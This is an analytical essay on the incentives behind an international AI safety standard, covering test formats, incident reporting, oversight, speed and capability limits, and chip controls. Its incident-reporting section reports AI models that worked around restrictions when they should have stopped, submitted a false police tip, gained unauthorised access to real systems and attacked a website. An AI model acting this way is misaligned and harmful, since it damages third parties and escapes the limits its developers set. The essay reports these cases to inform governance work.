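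A company that discovers a rival is racing can only race too, sue, or complain to a government, but a state can also attack. Rendall and colleagues discuss cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, and they warn that a race could make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. The threat of sabotage might discourage racing, but it could also lead a state to hide its work or strike first.

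A government is also not a single player with a stable view of the future. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year cycle of American presidential elections, which favors policies that bring quick benefits. AI companies also lobby governments. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some companies exaggerate the threat from China to avoid regulation, much as interest groups exaggerated foreign threats in the past. Companies that profit from racing could therefore persuade a government that it is in a race.

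Finally, the models include only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this as reasonable for now because few countries have the computing power and skilled people to compete, but they expect more players would make a pause harder to sustain. With many developers, the least cautious one may determine how much risk everyone faces.

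## Which incentives each part of an AI safety standard would face

An agreement to slow AI development would be the hardest part of an international safety standard to keep, but such a standard would also have easier parts. The test used for older rules was whether a state would gain by quietly breaking a duty while the others kept it. Applied to AI, it gives a different answer for each part:

| Part of the standard | Closest case | Would a quiet breach pay? |
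|---|---|---|
| Shared terms, test formats and incident categories | Radio phrases | Rarely, once everyone uses the same ones |
| Incident reporting | Disease reporting | Yes, unless somebody else exposes the incident |
| Independent testing and national supervision | Airline oversight and flag states | Yes, by sparing national companies cost and delay |
| Limits on capability or speed | Limits on oil discharges and CFC production | Yes, and the gain could be very large |

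### Terms, test formats and incident categories

One kind of safety test measures how much a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Volunteers attempt the main steps in a simulation, some with the model and some without it, and the testers compare their success rates. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) calls this a threat simulation assessment. Suppose 20 per cent of the volunteers succeed without the model and 30 per cent with it. One laboratory could report this as an increase of 10 percentage points, and another as an increase of 50 per cent. If a rule banned models that raise success by more than 25 per cent, a government that saw only the first figure might allow the model.

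A common format would prevent such mistakes, and laboratories that adopted it would have little reason to stop using it. At present, organisations often define their own terms. For example, Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, defined "evaluation", "benchmark", "test" and "task" in a call for research proposals.

Choosing a common format requires bargaining, because the party whose format is chosen can keep its software and past results, while the others must repeat their tests. Many candidates already exist. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister ask the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts. The article names the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's recommendation on ethics and the standards of two technical bodies.

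A mismatch in AI terms can go unnoticed for longer than one in radio phrases. A crew that hears an unfamiliar phrase can ask the controller to repeat it, but two governments could use "high risk" in different senses for years without realizing it.

The definitions in an AI safety standard can also trigger costly duties. If a "serious incident" is defined as one that causes actual damage, a company need not report that its model broke into a computer system but left it unharmed. A government that wants to spare its companies this duty will argue for the narrow definition. Negotiations over definitions would therefore partly decide how much the reporting rule costs, even if they look like technical work on vocabulary.

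### Incident reporting

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. According to its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in most cases the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

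In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI when the report came out. The inquiry began in the summer, so it was not a penalty for the October disclosure. But CBS News reported that the commission had asked for documents on safety incidents. A company that investigates an incident thoroughly creates records that a regulator may later use against it.

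Much of the benefit of an AI incident report goes to others, as with a report of an outbreak. Anthropic disclosed in July that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. Any other company using that partner could then check its own tests.

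An AI incident is easier to miss than an outbreak, which produces patients whom other countries can diagnose. The Philadelphia police had the false tip but did not know that an AI model had written it. Anthropic's search covered 481 million transcripts, and a company that searched less would find fewer incidents and look safer. Penalties for concealment could strengthen this incentive to search less, as they can with disease surveillance.

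An international rule would also depend on two decisions to report, one by the company and one by its government. Suppose a company finds 60 per cent of its incidents and reports 70 per cent of those to its government, which passes half of those reports on to other governments. The other governments then learn of 21 per cent of all incidents (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5). The last step may be the least reliable, since a government might not want to reveal a flaw in a model that its armed forces use.

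The American and Chinese governments have taken steps towards an incident hotline, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline makes reporting quicker but does little to change whether a government wants to report.

AI incidents may be easier to report than disease outbreaks because when several companies report similar failures, customers have less reason to leave any one of them. A company may therefore be more willing to report if it expects its rivals to do the same. OpenAI, for example, had disclosed an incident before Anthropic's July announcement. But nobody knows how many incidents companies have not disclosed.

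### Independent testing and national supervision

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. An international standard could build on such national systems, as in aviation. Each government would supervise its own developers, and an international body would audit the governments.

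Inspectors of AI companies may be unable to publish their most informative evidence, a difficulty that airline inspectors rarely face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

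Governments can read each other's full aviation audits, and an airline's maintenance records would not help a rival much. But evidence about an AI model's safety may show competitors how to build a better model. A foreign government would therefore have to trust an evaluator's conclusion without seeing the reasons for it, or persuade the developer's home state to share valuable secrets.

Inspectors also know less about what to check. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it can't do certain dangerous things. Testers learn something about a model's limits if it solves 40 of 100 hard problems, but if it solves all 100, they know only that it can do at least that much. The post suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has yet solved. Until better tests exist, an audit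 could show that a regulator follows its procedures without showing that the models it approves are safe, a problem that aviation audits have to a lesser degree.

A shipowner can escape a strict government by registering the ship in another country, which takes little more than paperwork. An AI developer needs specialists, data centres and a lot of electricity, so moving would be slow and expensive. If moving costs $2 billion and testing costs $300 million a year, a company that moves to a country that requires no tests would need almost seven years to recover the cost. If the rules also delay a product worth $5 billion, the company would recover the cost immediately. Testing requirements alone are therefore unlikely to drive many developers abroad, but limits on what they may build could.

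A developer can also move only part of its work, for example by keeping its staff at home and renting computing power in a lenient country. To prevent this, supervision would have to cover where a company trains and runs its models as well as where it is registered.

A developer doesn't need to move abroad if its own government is lenient. Liberia and Panama compete for ship registration fees and can lose customers if ports distrust their flags. The leading AI states care more about military and economic strength, so they may resemble Russia, which registers tankers to get its oil delivered. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled, though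 this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

### Limits on speed

A developer that slows down may lose customers, staff and its lead, while everyone shares whatever safety it gains. Still, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

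The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thought it slightly too low. That is at most half a day per week of delay, because Anthropic's other research continues, which also means the delay probably sets the company back by less than six full weeks. The estimate covers only time, not any benefit from better security and alignment.

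Amodei proposed a different kind of speed limit for everyone. Companies increasingly use AI models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. He suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could be used for this purpose. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Forecasters expect these waiting periods to have more effect than the delay to pretraining:

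| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. They note that Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't confirm the model.

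A waiting period would be hard to police from outside. Inspectors in any port could see whether a tanker had the required tanks, but an inspector would have to be inside an AI company to see which model its researchers were using. Embedded evaluators could check this if the home government required companies to admit them and let them speak freely.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick for limiting capability itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. Its score depends on the probabilities, *p*, that it gave to the fragments that actually came next:

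loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the right fragment a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Better models score lower on both measures. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

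Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

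In Anthropic's answer on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the results of pretraining, and companies then improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In Kaplan's figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. A limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

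The companies' losses also can't be compared, because each company measures its models on its own private computer code. The same model would score better on tidy, repetitive code than on unusual code. A common test text would solve this, but companies could train their models on it if they knew its contents, so an outside body would have to keep the text secret and run the test.

The choice of yardstick also affects which company has to stop first. Take two invented companies:

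| | Loss (lower is more capable) | Capability index (higher is more capable) |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.78 | 150 |
| Company B | 0.82 | 155 |

A limit at a loss of 0.76 would probably stop A first, while a limit at an index of 157 would probably stop B first. Both may prefer either limit to an unrestrained race but disagree about which to adopt, like two countries that want the same radio band. Kaplan's objections need not be a bargaining tactic, since the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 supports them whatever Anthropic stands to gain.

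Other yardsticks have problems of their own:

| Yardstick | Who suggested or publishes it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | OpenAI | Misses improvements made after pretraining |
| Computing power used for AI research | The AI Futures Project | More efficient methods achieve more with the same chips |
| Share of AI research that AI performs | Anthropic | Outsiders can't see it without access to the company |
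| Combined score on many tests | Epoch AI | Testers learn the score only once the model exists |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better measure than computing power alone, because much progress comes from using computers more efficiently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share of research done by AI as information for the public and doesn't propose a limit on it. Combined scores capture improvements that perplexity misses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its index accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

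An agreed measure would still have to be enforced. A company just short of the limit could gain an enormous advantage by crossing it, and under OpenAI's proposal it would measure itself. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of OpenAI's essays, whereas Kaplan's reply mentions embedded evaluators. With self-measurement, enforcement would be weaker than under the old limits on oil discharges, when a patrol aircraft could at least photograph the slick.

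Altman reportedly told employees in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). A company that means this is in an assurance game, and good measurements would help it. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

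### Selling only from certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an international body that would certify countries instead of individual companies. The body would check whether a government supervises its AI developers properly. Other governments would refuse to import AI products or goods made with AI from countries without a certificate.

Such a rule would remove much of the benefit of moving to a lenient country, because a developer there would lose its foreign customers. Importing governments would also not have to inspect every developer themselves. Aviation is the precedent, since governments may refuse aircraft whose home state certifies them to a lower standard.

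The European Union already makes access to its market conditional on compliance with AI safety rules, although it checks companies rather than their home states. Its AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act. Those with the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a model off the market.

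The leading American companies did not leave Europe when the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but the Act binds both companies. This is some evidence that a large market can get foreign developers to accept testing and reporting, but weaker evidence that they obey, because the EU has been able to fine them for only a few months.

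The EU has already softened other parts of the Act. Its costly rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to wait until December 2027 for most of these uses. Lack of preparation had also delayed the English tests for pilots.

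Excluding a leading AI state would be much harder than fining a company. A European government that bans an unsafe airline loses a few flights, and passengers can take another carrier. If it banned all American AI, hospitals, banks and ministries would lose tools they may depend on. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. As with trade bans under the ozone treaty, the threat of exclusion is weaker when carrying it out would badly hurt the excluding country.

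The United States and China could also put little pressure on each other by closing their AI markets, because little access remains to withdraw. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, and American officials already describe Chinese models as dangerous.

Conditions on market access also don't cover all the AI development that matters. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and largely exempts research done before a model goes on sale. A state could meet every condition for selling AI abroad while building a more dangerous model for its own use.

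### Controlling the supply of chips

Frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Governments could let these companies sell only to countries with adequate supervision. The proposal by Trager and colleagues includes such a ban on exports to uncertified countries.

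Shipyards were a similar checkpoint for the tanker rules, and the few CFC producers were one for the Montreal Protocol. A chip rule would be especially useful for limits on computing power, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model can do.

The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but mainly to keep its lead. Amodei wants safety talks with China while the controls stay in place. Amodei supports three bills, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, as ways to restrain China (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has taken the opposite side on China all year (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

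Export controls on chips give China a reason to follow a safety rule only if following it would bring more chips. If the controls remain whatever China does, they mostly give it a reason to make its own chips. A safety agreement could offer chips in return for inspections, but the United States would then lose some of the lead that the controls protect. American officials would accept such an agreement only if they valued Chinese restraint more than the lead they would lose.

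The supply of chips gives other countries less power over the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in production and could jointly threaten to withhold their products. But all four depend on the United States for security, and their companies would lose some of their biggest customers by withholding products.

### Help for weaker regulators

Some governments would fail to supervise AI developers because they lack experts, just as some fail to inspect airlines. Money and training can solve this, as when the ozone fund helped poorer countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Finlay's article calls for a trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, so that poorer countries can take part in AI talks. It also suggests that small groups of countries test new rules together, as financial regulators already do.

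Taking part in negotiations costs a country less than running an AI inspectorate, which would have to compete with AI companies for staff. A fund large enough to help poorer countries pay for inspectorates could make it harder for developers to find a country without effective supervision. It might also give those countries a reason to accept a certification system that they would otherwise see as a barrier to their exports.

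This would do little to bind the leading AI states. They may also lack inspectors, but they can afford to hire them. Aviation audits found that states had improved their staff qualifications much more than their record of fixing known faults. An American or Chinese AI regulator could likewise employ excellent experts but lack permission to stop a national company.

### Protection for those who report

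A government can encourage companies to report incidents by punishing concealed ones more severely than disclosed ones. The United States has done this in aviation since the 1970s. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person responsible reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

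A similar rule for AI could waive fines for incidents that a company reports quickly, but let victims keep their right to sue. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks liability alone isn't enough. Liability conflicts somewhat with frank reporting, because a report can become evidence in a lawsuit and company lawyers may advise saying as little as possible. A waiver may also be too generous to a company that repeats the same mistake, so it would need to end after a few similar incidents.

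Protecting individual employees makes it riskier for a company to conceal incidents. An engineer who can safely tell a regulator about a hidden incident makes exposure more likely, as doctors and journalists do for outbreaks. The Paris Declaration promises confidential channels for such reports. Anthropic also expects its embedded evaluators to report incidents, which would make disclosure depend less on its managers.

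The equivalent of a waiver between states would be a promise not to impose new trade or chip restrictions because of an incident that a government had reported. Countries have often broken the comparable rule on travel bans, and rivals would have even more reason to use what they learned. Protection for individuals may also exclude state secrets. An engineer who told a foreign government about a failure in a military AI system could be prosecuted at home, even if the other country badly needed the warning.
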